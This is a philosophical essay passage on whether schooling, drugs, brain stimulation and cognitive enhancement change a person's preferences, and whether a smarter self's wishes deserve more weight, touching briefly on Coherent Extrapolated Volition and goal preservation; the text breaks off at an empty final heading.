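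If college did make the winners more patient, it probably didn't do so by making them more intelligent. The winners had on average about 0.4 more years of college, which adds up to about half an IQ point at 1.2 points a year. If patience rose with IQ only as steeply as it does between different people, half a point would make the winners about 0.3 percentage points more likely to wait. Perez-Arce found a difference more than twenty times as large.

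The economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan, whom Perez-Arce quotes, offer a better explanation. They think schooling turns students' attention to the future and gives them practice at imagining it. In Dietrich and List's model, this would be a change in which features of an option motivate a person, and the underlying weighing of those features could stay the same. Kunt Šimunović (2024), in *Education increases patience*, also found more patience after a larger increase in schooling, when a Turkish reform raised compulsory education from five years to eight.

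The evidence on risk is contradictory. In 1972 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for children born from September 1957 onwards. *Does Education Affect Risk Aversion?* (Jung, 2014) used a 2009 survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks on a ten-point scale. Among people without higher education, those affected by the reform were 0.43 points more averse to risk, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Studies in which more able people seem slightly more willing to take risks would suggest the opposite.

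The effect is suspiciously large. In this group the reform added only about a quarter of a year of schooling on average, because most pupils already stayed until 16. If schooling caused the whole difference, a full extra year would have to move someone by about 1.7 points, nearly a standard deviation. Jung's direct estimate of the effect of a year is only about a quarter of a point and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jung suggests that a little more schooling makes people more aware of the risks they face. If so, their beliefs changed, and they may dislike risk no more than before.

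Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) studied the same reform in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*. They surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of the cut-off date and had them make 25 choices between risks with real money at stake. The reform had raised people's qualifications and incomes, but it had no effect on the risks they took or the quality of their decisions. This study deserves more weight than Jung's because its participants were closer in age and had a reason to choose carefully.

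Schooling improved decisions in a randomised trial in Malawi, described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. In 2012 Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues picked classrooms at random from 33 secondary schools and gave the girls a year's fees and a small allowance, at a total cost of about $70 a girl. Four years later the researchers asked the young women to divide sums of money between safer and riskier options, and between earlier and later dates. They scored how closely each woman's choices fitted some utility function, which is the idea behind Afriat's index.

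The women who had been in ninth grade when the money arrived scored about three percentage points higher than the comparison group on both tasks. The payments had also made them less likely to drop out and 14 percentage points more likely to pass their national exam. The women who had been in tenth grade scored no higher than the comparison group, and the payments hadn't improved their schooling. This makes schooling a more likely cause of the higher scores than the cash.

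This is good evidence for the second kind of change described at the start, in which someone becomes more consistent. It doesn't show that the women came to want different things. Becoming cleverer doesn't fully explain the improvement in consistency either, because changes in ability, personality and preferences together accounted for only about a third of it.

It is unclear why a year of school helped in Malawi but made no difference in England. Perhaps the English participants, who had handled their own money for decades, had already learned from experience whatever the extra year taught.

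### What the lessons contain

An extra year of school gives pupils practice at thinking, but it also exposes them to what their teachers want them to believe. A reform in China changed the beliefs being taught without adding class time. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high-school politics textbooks, province by province. The education ministry had said that schools should give students "a correct value system". In each province, pupils who started high school the year before the switch used the old books throughout, and those who started the next year used the new ones.

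For *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University from 29 provinces. Because the provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years, they could compare students of the same age who had used different books, and allow for lasting differences between provinces. The new books mostly had their intended effect. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery was rarer, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits.

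These results include more than one kind of change. Someone who now thinks that officials rarely take bribes has a new belief, and if she trusts officials more as a result, only a derived preference has changed. The shift on democracy is partly a change of concept, which makes it a mild example of the fourth kind of change, in which a person comes to see the world in different terms. Students with the new books were more likely to say that political participation defines a democracy, and they also rated China as more democratic. We can't tell from the survey whether any student's final preferences changed.

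The students' behaviour changed less than their opinions. They were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they were not significantly more active in politics. The government's new books promoted concern for the environment, yet the students who used them became less keen on protecting it, perhaps because they saw protection as a threat to economic growth.

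Everyone in the survey had been admitted to one of the most selective universities in China, so a textbook can evidently change the attitudes of even very able people. In the studies of schooling above, when a reform keeps pupils in class for another year and their attitudes change, what they were taught that year is therefore at least as likely a cause as any gain in intelligence.

Teachers can also change behaviour by presenting arguments. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which students who took a class on animal ethics later ate less meat at a local restaurant. This is a real-life version of the example of the man who gives up meat, but without the enhancement. We can't tell from restaurant receipts which kind of change took place.

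Children can learn patience at school. Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, studied lessons meant to help children look ahead and control themselves when choosing between now and later. The children became more patient, and the effect was still present three years later. Alan and Ertac also observe that programmes designed to raise the cognitive skills of disadvantaged children seem to have helped them mainly through other skills. If so, an improvement in children's choices after such a programme may not be due to higher intelligence.

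### Training the memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it, as in mental arithmetic. It may affect patience. To compare £50 today with £60 in a month, a person has to keep both in mind, and the £50 is easier to picture. In experiments that *The Effects of Financial Education on Impulsive Decision Making* summarises, people chose more impulsively while doing a task that used up their working memory. The task presumably made them less able to think about next month, rather than making them care less about it.

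In 2011 Warren Bickel and colleagues tried the reverse. They gave memory exercises, such as repeating lists of digits backwards, to people in treatment for stimulant misuse, and gave a control group of patients a sham version. According to NEJM Clinician, there were 27 patients in all, and each control patient's pay depended on the scores of someone in the training group, so that the two groups would earn similar amounts. After 4 to 15 sessions, the trained patients discounted future rewards less steeply, while the control group's discounting hadn't changed.

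This result seemed to show that strengthening a mental ability changes a preference. But the patients' scores on the other cognitive tests didn't improve, so the training hadn't made them generally more intelligent. The sample was also very small, with only 27 people.

Later trials have mostly been disappointing. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a second team used almost the same exercises with people who had a different addiction and found no effect on patience. *No Effect of Commercial Cognitive Training on Brain Activity, Choice Behavior* (2017) reports a larger trial, which compared Lumosity, a commercial brain-training programme, with ordinary online video games in 128 healthy young adults. Lumosity users got better at the exercises, but their decisions didn't change, and their scores on other tests rose no more than those of people who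 only took the tests twice.

In at least one later success, mentioned in *Exploring the impacts of implicit context association and arithmetic booster*, memory training made adolescents from poorer families more patient. The same paper also cites a large sample in which people with better working memories were no less impulsive to begin with, which makes it harder to see why training should help.

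The failed trials didn't raise intelligence, so they can't show whether preferences would change if it rose. The same is true of a 2025 trial with 103 healthy older adults. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports that three months of brain training improved performance only on the tasks that people had practised.

Patience does respond to something much simpler, a reminder of the future. In one experiment, people became more willing to wait when they were reminded, while choosing, of pleasant events coming up in their own lives. Their memory hadn't improved, but the reminder brought the future to mind, much as Becker and Mulligan think school does.

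### Drugs

Drugs should provide a cleaner test than school does, because the same volunteer can take the drug one week and a placebo the next, while their upbringing and friends stay the same. But the drugs do little for a healthy mind. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014) summarise the reviews in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved healthy people's memory after a delay, but one review of trials found no significant improvement in their attention or in executive functions such as planning. Modafinil clearly helps people who have missed a night's sleep. In rested people, it improved performance on some tasks, had no effect on many others, and occasionally made performance worse.

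In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested both drugs, and a third stimulant, dexamphetamine, on a harder kind of problem. Volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items they could fit in an imaginary knapsack with a weight limit. They spent longer and tried more combinations on the drugs than on a placebo. But each attempt improved their result less, and their final answers were no better, and on average slightly worse.

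The stimulants therefore seem to have acted on motivation. People worked harder at the puzzle without reasoning better about it, so a manager who judged the drugs by visible effort would consider them a success. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the volunteers' behaviour fits either a change in the reward (they wanted a good answer more) or a change in the planner (they became worse at noticing when an approach was hopeless).

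In a 2015 study, Molly Crockett and colleagues offered volunteers money in return for painful electric shocks. The shocks went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to a stranger, but the volunteer always kept the money. On a placebo, people generally wanted more money to hurt the stranger than to be hurt themselves. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made them give up almost twice as much money to prevent shocks to either person. Levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that raises dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger.

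Neither drug is supposed to make people cleverer, and the volunteers had learned nothing new about shocks. So what people are willing to do to each other for money can change without any gain in intelligence. Of the drug studies, this one comes closest to showing a change in final preferences. The effect of a single dose seems closer to a mood, since it wears off, but that seems less true for someone who takes the drug every day for years.

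The result bears on enhancement because the same brain chemical can serve several functions. Maslen and colleagues list several drugs that act on dopamine among the candidates for improving memory and attention. A student who took one of them for an exam might also become a little less reluctant to let strangers suffer, but no one has checked whether this happens.

These drugs can also give people a new desire in a more familiar way, by making them dependent. Maslen and colleagues cite a national survey in which almost one in twenty of those who used prescription stimulants without a medical reason met the criteria for dependence or abuse. Stigler and Becker would deny that such a person's tastes have changed, though his family would probably say they have.

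### Brain stimulation

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Darby and Pascual-Leone, 2017) reviews 48 papers on how magnetic pulses and weak electric currents applied through the scalp affect moral judgement and behaviour.

Many of the experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither player gets anything, so she has to give up money to punish a stingy offer. In one experiment, slow magnetic pulses over the right side of the frontal lobe increased people's acceptance of unfair offers by about 35%, though they judged the offers to be just as unfair. In another, pulses over the same region made people acting as jurors choose lighter punishments, though they blamed the criminals as much as before.

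Here people's choices changed but their moral beliefs did not. Whether their preferences changed depends on which view is right about the woman who thinks it wrong to eat meat but orders the lamb. On the economist's view they did, and on the rival view the pulses only changed which of two preferences people acted on.

Whether these treatments make people kinder can also depend on the situation. In another study, a current over the right frontal lobe made people offer about a third more when the other player could punish them for meanness, but less when the other player could not. Reversing the current reversed both effects. Darby and Pascual-Leone suggest that the current made people more sensitive to what others expect of them. They conclude that stimulation can alter moral behaviour but is unlikely to improve it in every situation.

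Another team found that slow pulses over the same region reduced giving in both games. I would not put much weight on any one of these results, because researchers don't know exactly what a given pattern of stimulation does to the cells underneath and, as Darby and Pascual-Leone warn, journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. The experiments tested moral behaviour, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone's reasoning improved. Together, though, they show that fairly crude interference with the front of the brain can change social choices within minutes.

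### Implants

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes implanted in the brain, which can run for years. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and occasionally for severe psychiatric illness. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. He had never paid much attention to Johnny Cash, and preferred the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and Dutch music. Some months after the operation he heard Cash on the radio and was moved. He bought the records and soon listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

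Of all the cases in this section, this one looks most like a change in a final preference. He liked the music for its own sake, no argument or discovery explains why, and the liking came and went with the current. Stigler and Becker could reply that the electrodes made him better at enjoying Cash, as practice makes a novice better at enjoying Bach. But an ability gained through practice wouldn't disappear when the battery ran out. The current can't have carried any information about country music, but it may have made whatever he happened to hear at the right moment unusually rewarding. If so, he would have developed a passion for other music if the radio had been tuned to a different station.

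Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities. Some ethicists have written as if such changes were well established. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the literature and argued that the evidence was much thinner than the debate suggested, because a great many papers discussed a small number of first-hand reports. Their criticism is a reason to doubt that large changes are common, but it doesn't rule them out, since few of the original studies set out to look for them.

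Even a careful study would have trouble separating the direct effects of stimulation from the effects of recovery. A man who has spent decades checking locks and washing his hands will live very differently once he can stop. He may take up hobbies, leave his wife or change his job, and his relatives may say he has become another person. The electrodes could have changed some of what he wants, but he could also have wanted some of these things all along and been too ill to do them. Switching the stimulator off helps to separate these explanations only for changes that disappear quickly, as the taste for Johnny Cash did.

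The brain-computer interfaces that companies such as Neuralink have been testing in people with paralysis mostly record brain signals so that someone who can't move or speak can control a cursor or produce words. This restores a person's ability to act on her preferences without changing how she reasons. If a patient in one of these trials later wanted a different life, the first explanation to consider would be that the device had made that life possible.

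## Would a smarter self's preferences deserve more weight?

Suppose Nora sings in an amateur choir and is considering a cognitive enhancement much stronger than any that exists in 2026. People who have had it usually lose interest in their old hobbies and take up mathematics, and they say they are glad. Nora expects that her enhanced self would think her evenings at choir practice were wasted. She could take this as a reason to refuse the enhancement, or as evidence that she is wasting her evenings now.

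### What people would want if they knew more

The simplest account of what is good for someone is that she gets what she wants, but this fails when her wants rest on mistakes. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Many philosophers have therefore turned to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoned better.

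John Stuart Mill suggested in 1861 that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Mill's "competent judges" could be other people, but later writers asked what the person herself would want if she were better informed. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it survives when the person confronts the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. The economist John Harsanyi thought that social policy should serve the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose.

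These accounts overlook that a better-informed self has different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, mentions someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to check. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire to solve hard problems has little to do with what would make the labourer's own life go well.

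Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what her idealised self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. His informed self, who may not be thirsty, would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The enhanced Nora might therefore find the choir boring and still want the present Nora to keep singing, just as a father who is tired of picture books may want his daughter to love them. On Railton's account, only the enhanced Nora's advice to the present Nora counts.

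### From idealisation to deference

Railton's account doesn't mention enhancement. To conclude from it that Nora should defer to her enhanced self, we need something like the following argument:

1. What is good for Nora is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information and reasoned perfectly.
2. The enhancement would bring her closer to that condition.
3. The closer she comes to that condition, the better she can judge what is good for the present Nora.
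4. The enhanced person's judgement would have authority for Nora, because it would still be her own.

If all this is true, the enhanced self's opinion deserves more weight whenever the two disagree about what is good for Nora. This conclusion covers only her own good. People also care about things that don't benefit them, and most defenders of these theories accept that someone can knowingly sacrifice her own good for another person's.

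### Why improve on actual desires?

David Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think desires make things good have no reason to idealise those desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery couldn't make the reading more correct. Similarly, if there is no fact about what is good for Nora apart from her desires, her better-informed desires can't be more correct than her current ones.

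Sobel replies by describing a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean her palate between flavours and make sure that she hasn't just brushed her teeth. They don't need an opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer, because they only want her to respond to the taste of each ice cream without other tastes mixed in. Information serves the same purpose in larger choices by ensuring that a person wants the option itself and not a false idea of it.

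This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports only some kinds of idealisation. If a surgeon replaced the woman's taste buds before the test, the result would show only her tastes after the surgery. An enhancement that helps Nora understand her options is like cleaning her palate. One that changes how she responds to music is more like the surgery, and Sobel's reply gives her no reason to defer to the preferences it produces. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several other possible idealisations, including vivid imagination, the removal of biases and the result of a long process of argument. These might not all lead to the same preferences.

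### Comparing very different lives

To advise Nora well, her idealised self has to know what each life open to her would be like. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single mind could know this. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains the problem with another comparison to ice cream. Someone can compare liquorice and peach by trying one after the other, because eating liquorice doesn't change her tastes. But someone deciding whether to live sympathetically, alert to how other people feel, or in "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. A person normally needs to be sympathetic already to appreciate the sympathetic life fully, and obtuse to appreciate the obtuse one. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no character of its own to base a preference on.

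*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out related objections that Sobel raised in 1994. If the advisor lives the possible lives one after another, each will affect how it experiences the next. A career in nightclubs would feel different after ten years in a convent than it would to someone who went straight into it, so the verdict may depend on the order of the lives. The advisor could instead forget each life after living it and recover all its memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others is very different from living it, and recovering so many memories might drive the advisor mad. Even if it stayed sane, it might see Nora's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

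There are reasonable replies to most of this. Anton Tupa argues, in a thesis summarised in gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, that an advisor can judge a life without adopting its point of view. Living a life can also make someone a worse judge of it. A commenter on the Muehlhauser essay pointed out that a heroin addict is convinced that heroin is a great idea. The same commenter blamed the "better off dead" verdict on loss aversion, the human tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An advisor used to bliss would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. An advisor that compared outcomes, rather than changes from its own position, would not have this bias.

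Disagreement among well-informed selves might also be acceptable. If some versions of Nora recommend the choir and others recommend mathematics, perhaps neither life is better for her. Nora could treat her possible selves like the set of utility functions that represents a person with an incomplete ranking, and follow them only when they agree. However, this would give no special weight to the self that a particular treatment happened to produce.

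Another solution is to require less of the advisor. Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, pointed out in 1995 that it would take lifetimes to learn enough. But he thought it would be a mistake to limit the advisor to the science of the day, because that might imply that smoking was good for a man in 1900 and bad for his grandson. Norlin suggests a better limit, which is everything the person herself is capable of knowing. A man in 1900 could have understood that smoking causes cancer if someone had told him. This limit saves the theory but weakens the argument for deferring to a smarter self. If only what Nora could grasp with her present mind is relevant, insights that require an enhanced mind have no bearing on what is good for her.

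### Is an enhanced self closer to the ideal?

Muehlhauser and his co-author distinguish idealised agents, who have perfect information and reasoning by definition, from extrapolated agents, who result from putting the original person through some process. An enhanced Nora would be an extrapolated agent. She would be cleverer, but she wouldn't automatically know more about choirs, and she might have forgotten how lonely she was before she joined one. Philosophers can stipulate that idealisation changes only information and reasoning, but a surgeon can't guarantee that an enhancement will do the same. Electrodes gave one Dutch patient a passion for Johnny Cash, for example, without teaching him anything about country music.

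Nora's earlier choice between tea (worth 6 to her) and coffee (worth 10 if harmless and 0 if harmful, with a 0.8 chance of harm) shows why this matters. Suppose a free test could tell her whether coffee would harm her. She would drink coffee after a good result and tea after a bad one, so by her present preferences the test gives her an expected utility of

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8

This is better than the 6 she gets without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it to maximise expected utility. The present Nora therefore has good reason to let a better-informed self choose for her, even though an imperfect test would occasionally mislead her.

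But suppose that whatever informs her also makes her mind the harm less, so that harmful coffee is worth 7 to her. She will then drink coffee whatever the test shows. By her present preferences, this is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

So she would be better off staying ignorant and drinking tea. Railton's account might still favour the new preference if it came only from better information and reasoning. Nora would need a way to check that it did, and her enhanced self's confidence would not be enough.

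### A stranger's advice

Rosati also argued that a person may have no reason to care what her idealised self wants. Consider a woman who upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her idealised self needs empathy, which she lacks, to understand how they feel, so she may not care what that self wants for her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. She could reasonably say that self is a different person.

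According to Shemmer, Rosati was unsure how much this proves. The advisor may not need to be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that led the woman to seek advice. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals are among the things that motivate her now. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her empathetic self's advice would serve something she already wants.

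Shemmer adds that Railton doesn't explain how the advisor should adapt its own wishes to someone else's circumstances. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but only for his own convenience. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is supposed to define. Railton (2008), in *Reply to John Skorupski*, answers a similar worry by asking what the advisor would want to want if it had to live the rest of the actual person's life. It would then have a selfish reason to advise well.

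This also helps with a case from *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025). David is miserable in a foreign country, and there is a music festival near his apartment. His idealised self may have become a music lover who wants him to go. But if David feels nothing when he hears music, it seems odd to say that going would be good for him. An advisor who had to sit through the festival with David's present tastes would presumably tell him to stay at home. The case is more of a problem for anyone who thinks David should adopt a changed self's tastes.

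Shemmer's example of a religious conversion is harder to answer. The idealised self converts on evidence that permits conversion without requiring it, and then wants the actual self to convert too. Shemmer thinks the actual self can reasonably refuse. He proposes that advice should count only if the person receiving it could in principle reasonably accept it, meaning that at least one person they have good reason to trust could see the justification for it.

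### The chimpanzee's advice

In an online debate about technological progress, one participant imagined raising a chimpanzee to human intelligence and asking it how to reduce the suffering of chimpanzees. It would probably suggest things like democracy, health insurance and supermarkets, which other chimpanzees wouldn't appreciate.

Some of these suggestions are mistaken only about means. If the clever chimpanzee had to spend the rest of its life as an ordinary one, it would ask for plenty of fruit and treatment for its wounds. A vet can treat the chimpanzee without it having to understand health insurance. Railton's version of the theory handles such cases well.

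Democracy is a more difficult case, because male chimpanzees compete to dominate each other and some may want dominance for its own sake. The clever chimpanzee might look back on its years of fighting as a cruel waste of time. Mill would trust its judgement, because it has lived both lives and the other chimpanzees know only one. But it now remembers the old life with a very different mind, and may no longer appreciate how good it felt to win.

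We could ask what the clever chimpanzee would want to want if it returned to the forest. It may recommend dominance if it imagines going back with its old feelings, or peace if it keeps its new dislike of bullying. Railton's formula doesn't specify which of the chimpanzee's new attitudes should influence the advice, and that is what the two chimpanzees disagree about.

Shemmer's requirement doesn't help here either, because the ordinary chimpanzee can't follow the justification and knows nobody who can. Nora would be in a better position after a gain of ten IQ points, because her later self could explain most of its reasons in terms that she would have understood before, and her friends could judge whether they made sense. After a gain of seven standard deviations, which is tsvibt's goal, the present Nora would be more like the chimpanzee. Deference is therefore easiest to justify after a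 small gain, when the smarter self has the least to teach her.

### Extrapolating humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to the whole of humanity. He proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should have the goal of working out what people would want under better conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, quote his conditions, which include that we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings.

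In the easiest cases, the AI only has to correct a false belief. If a man wants water but reaches for a glass of bleach by mistake, the AI can use both facts to give him water instead. It predicts what people's smarter selves would want without making anyone smarter.

Muehlhauser and his co-author think this makes the proposal less vulnerable to Sobel's objections, because a method of estimating what is good for people only has to be accurate enough, while a definition has to be right in every case. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version would have to experience every life, so none could compare its own life with all the others. Also, if most paths led to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad.

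Different paths might also lead sane people to different values. Muehlhauser and Helm hope for some convergence. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires might become more alike if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. But their desires might equally become less alike if, like Ruth, they rebuilt their values from whatever they came across next.

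*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about patterns on a grid. They presumably have similar brains, so different ways of life were enough to give them very different ambitions. The LessWrong post *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate, because people differ more in their ideals than in their everyday wants. In reply, a commenter suggested finding out what people agree on now and extrapolating only from that.

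Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this problem by considering a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single path. If Nesov is right that each person has a fixed but unknown preference, good reasoning along different paths should lead a person to the same conclusions. If he is wrong, the AI will have less to act on as it extrapolates further, or its designers will have to choose a path. Nora has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the treatment she chooses and what she studies afterwards may partly determine which smarter self advises her.

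### Authenticity

Nora might object to the enhancement because the mathematician wouldn't be the real Nora. Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, describes two views of the "true self" that this kind of objection relies on. Essentialists believe each person has a stable core, so changing it would make the person less authentic. Existentialists believe people create themselves through their choices, so an enhancement can be authentic if it reflects values the person would endorse. If Nora has always wished she could follow a mathematical proof, an existentialist might say the treatment helps her become who she wants to be.

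Essentialism appeals to opponents of enhancement and existentialism to its supporters, so neither view is likely to persuade the other side. Gordon suggests asking whether particular beliefs are authentic, instead of whole selves. She adapts conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed for emotions induced by drugs. One condition is that an authentic belief responds to reasons, so the person would normally give it up if she met good evidence against it. A drug that fixed a belief too firmly for evidence to shift would fail this test, as brainwashing does, but a drug that merely helped someone remember what she had learned would pass.

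The same test could work for derived preferences. If the enhanced Nora leaves the choir because she thinks singing is damaging her hearing, we can ask whether she would return if she learned that it wasn't. A love of mathematics for its own sake is harder to test, because it doesn't depend on evidence in the same way. Another of Wasserman and Liao's conditions may be more useful here. They think a person can feel alienated from her earlier self when a drug changes her emotional responses, unless she deliberately sought the change. By this standard, Nora's love of mathematics would be authentic if she had the treatment to acquire it, but doubtful if she only wanted a better memory.

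In *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, Prince (2026) asks whether the desire for enhancement is itself authentic. This matters particularly for genetic enhancement, because an embryo has no earlier self whose values we could consult. Prince accepts that other people shape everyone's values. She argues that manipulation makes a value inauthentic, and that manipulation includes the pressure an oppressive society puts on people who fail to conform. Schools rank children by tests that favour some groups, employers demand qualifications, and people who do badly lose income and respect. Parents who want a more intelligent child may therefore be responding to the threat of these losses.

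This probably explains some of the demand for enhancement. If every child gained ten IQ points, none of them would rise in the rankings, so a wish to keep up with others is a poor reason for everyone to enhance. But intelligence can also help people understand an illness or discover a cure, which would be valuable even in a society without exams. A desire that began under social pressure may also survive when people understand where it came from. Brandt's test would be to present the parents with Prince's evidence, vividly and more than once, and see whether they still wanted the enhancement.

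### What radical enhancement might leave behind

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement even when people choose it freely. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable for human beings but might rightly have no value for members of another species. Experiences a person once valued could likewise lose their value for her if her abilities came to far exceed any human's. The enhanced Nora might find her friends' conversation as limited as a toddler's and drift away from them without making a mistake.

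Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) compares such changes to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented duplicates. A woman about to be replaced may believe that her duplicate will be glad about it, but that gives her no reason to want to be replaced. Similarly, Nora can accept that enhanced people are happy with their new lives and still not want to become one of them.

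Bostrom is more optimistic, arguing that people's values may already favour ways of life they can't yet appreciate, since what they value depends partly on what they would want if they were fully acquainted with it. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) argues that Bostrom's case that becoming posthuman would be better for us is deeply flawed. Bostrom's reply to someone like Agar also relies on a full-information theory, so it faces the same difficulties in comparing very different lives.

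A simpler reply is that growing up also changes what people value. A six-year-old who loves toy trains may become an adult who hardly thinks about them, but this is not a good reason for the child to avoid growing up. So losing things someone now values can't be enough to make a change bad for her. Agar could answer that children grow into a life they share with other people, whereas radical enhancement might leave Nora with nobody to share hers. That answer is weaker if her friends have the treatment too. It also doesn't apply to moderate enhancements, which Agar accepts, since a woman who gained ten IQ points would still have plenty to talk about with her choir.

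## How to judge a change in one's own preferences

Suppose Nora gives up trying to work out which of her selves is wiser. She still has to decide about the treatment. By her present preferences, her current life scores 10 and the enhanced life, with mathematics but without the choir, scores 6. By the preferences she would have after the treatment, her current life scores 2 and the enhanced life scores 9.

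| | Staying as she is | Enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| By her present preferences | 10 | 6 |
| By her enhanced self's preferences | 2 | 9 |

Each self prefers its own life, so the decision depends on how Nora combines the four numbers. Here are three simple rules:

| Rule | Staying | Enhanced life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only her present preferences | 10 | 6 | Stay |
| Judge each life by the preferences she would hold in it | 10 | 9 | Stay |
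| Let both selves judge both lives, with a weight of 0.25 for the present self and 0.75 for the later one | 4 | 8.25 | Enhance |

The third rule gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 for staying and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 9 = 8.25 for the enhanced life. Nora might choose these weights because most of the years at stake come after the treatment. This rule favours the enhanced life as long as the present self's weight is below 7/11, or about 0.64. The first two rules agree only because of the numbers in this example. If the enhanced self valued its own life at 11 instead of 9, the second rule would favour the treatment, as the third does.

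### Using present preferences

In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky made popular, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and foresees that he would kill them if he took it. He would be content as a murderer afterwards, but he sees that contentment as part of what is wrong with the pill.

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that people normally have a reason to protect their final preferences from change, because they are more likely to get what they want for its own sake if their future selves want it too. This is the case for the first rule, and it doesn't depend on selfishness or a dislike of novelty. Bostrom allows for exceptions. People might change their goals to win others' trust, for example, or have final preferences about what their own preferences should be.

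Preferences of that last kind are common. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he wants to value seriousness slightly less, and he suspects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. The first rule allows Giang to seek out Gail's company, because he already wants the change. Likewise, if Nora has always wished she cared more about mathematics, her 6 for the enhanced life should already reflect this.

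The main objection to the first rule is that it would have locked in our ancestors' values. Many people in 1600 thought that slavery was acceptable and that heretics deserved to burn. They would have had the same reason to fix their descendants' values that Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

Most of us are glad that our ancestors couldn't protect their values from change, but we are judging by our own values, just as the contented murderer would be. Our ancestors might have seen us much as Gandhi sees his later self. So the objection doesn't prove that protecting their values would have been irrational. But anyone who suspects that her own values contain mistakes as bad as theirs has a reason to be cautious about protecting them. If Nora wants to care about whatever is really worth caring about, her present preferences already favour leaving some room for change.

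One compromise is to accept changes that come from reasons and refuse those that come from tampering. Gandhi could listen to an argument for violence and still refuse the pill. This seems fair to most people, but a sufficiently clever persuader might lead someone almost anywhere through a series of arguments that each look reasonable. Nora's treatment is also hard to classify. It would give her no argument against the choir, but afterwards she might be able to follow arguments she can't follow now.

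### Being glad afterwards

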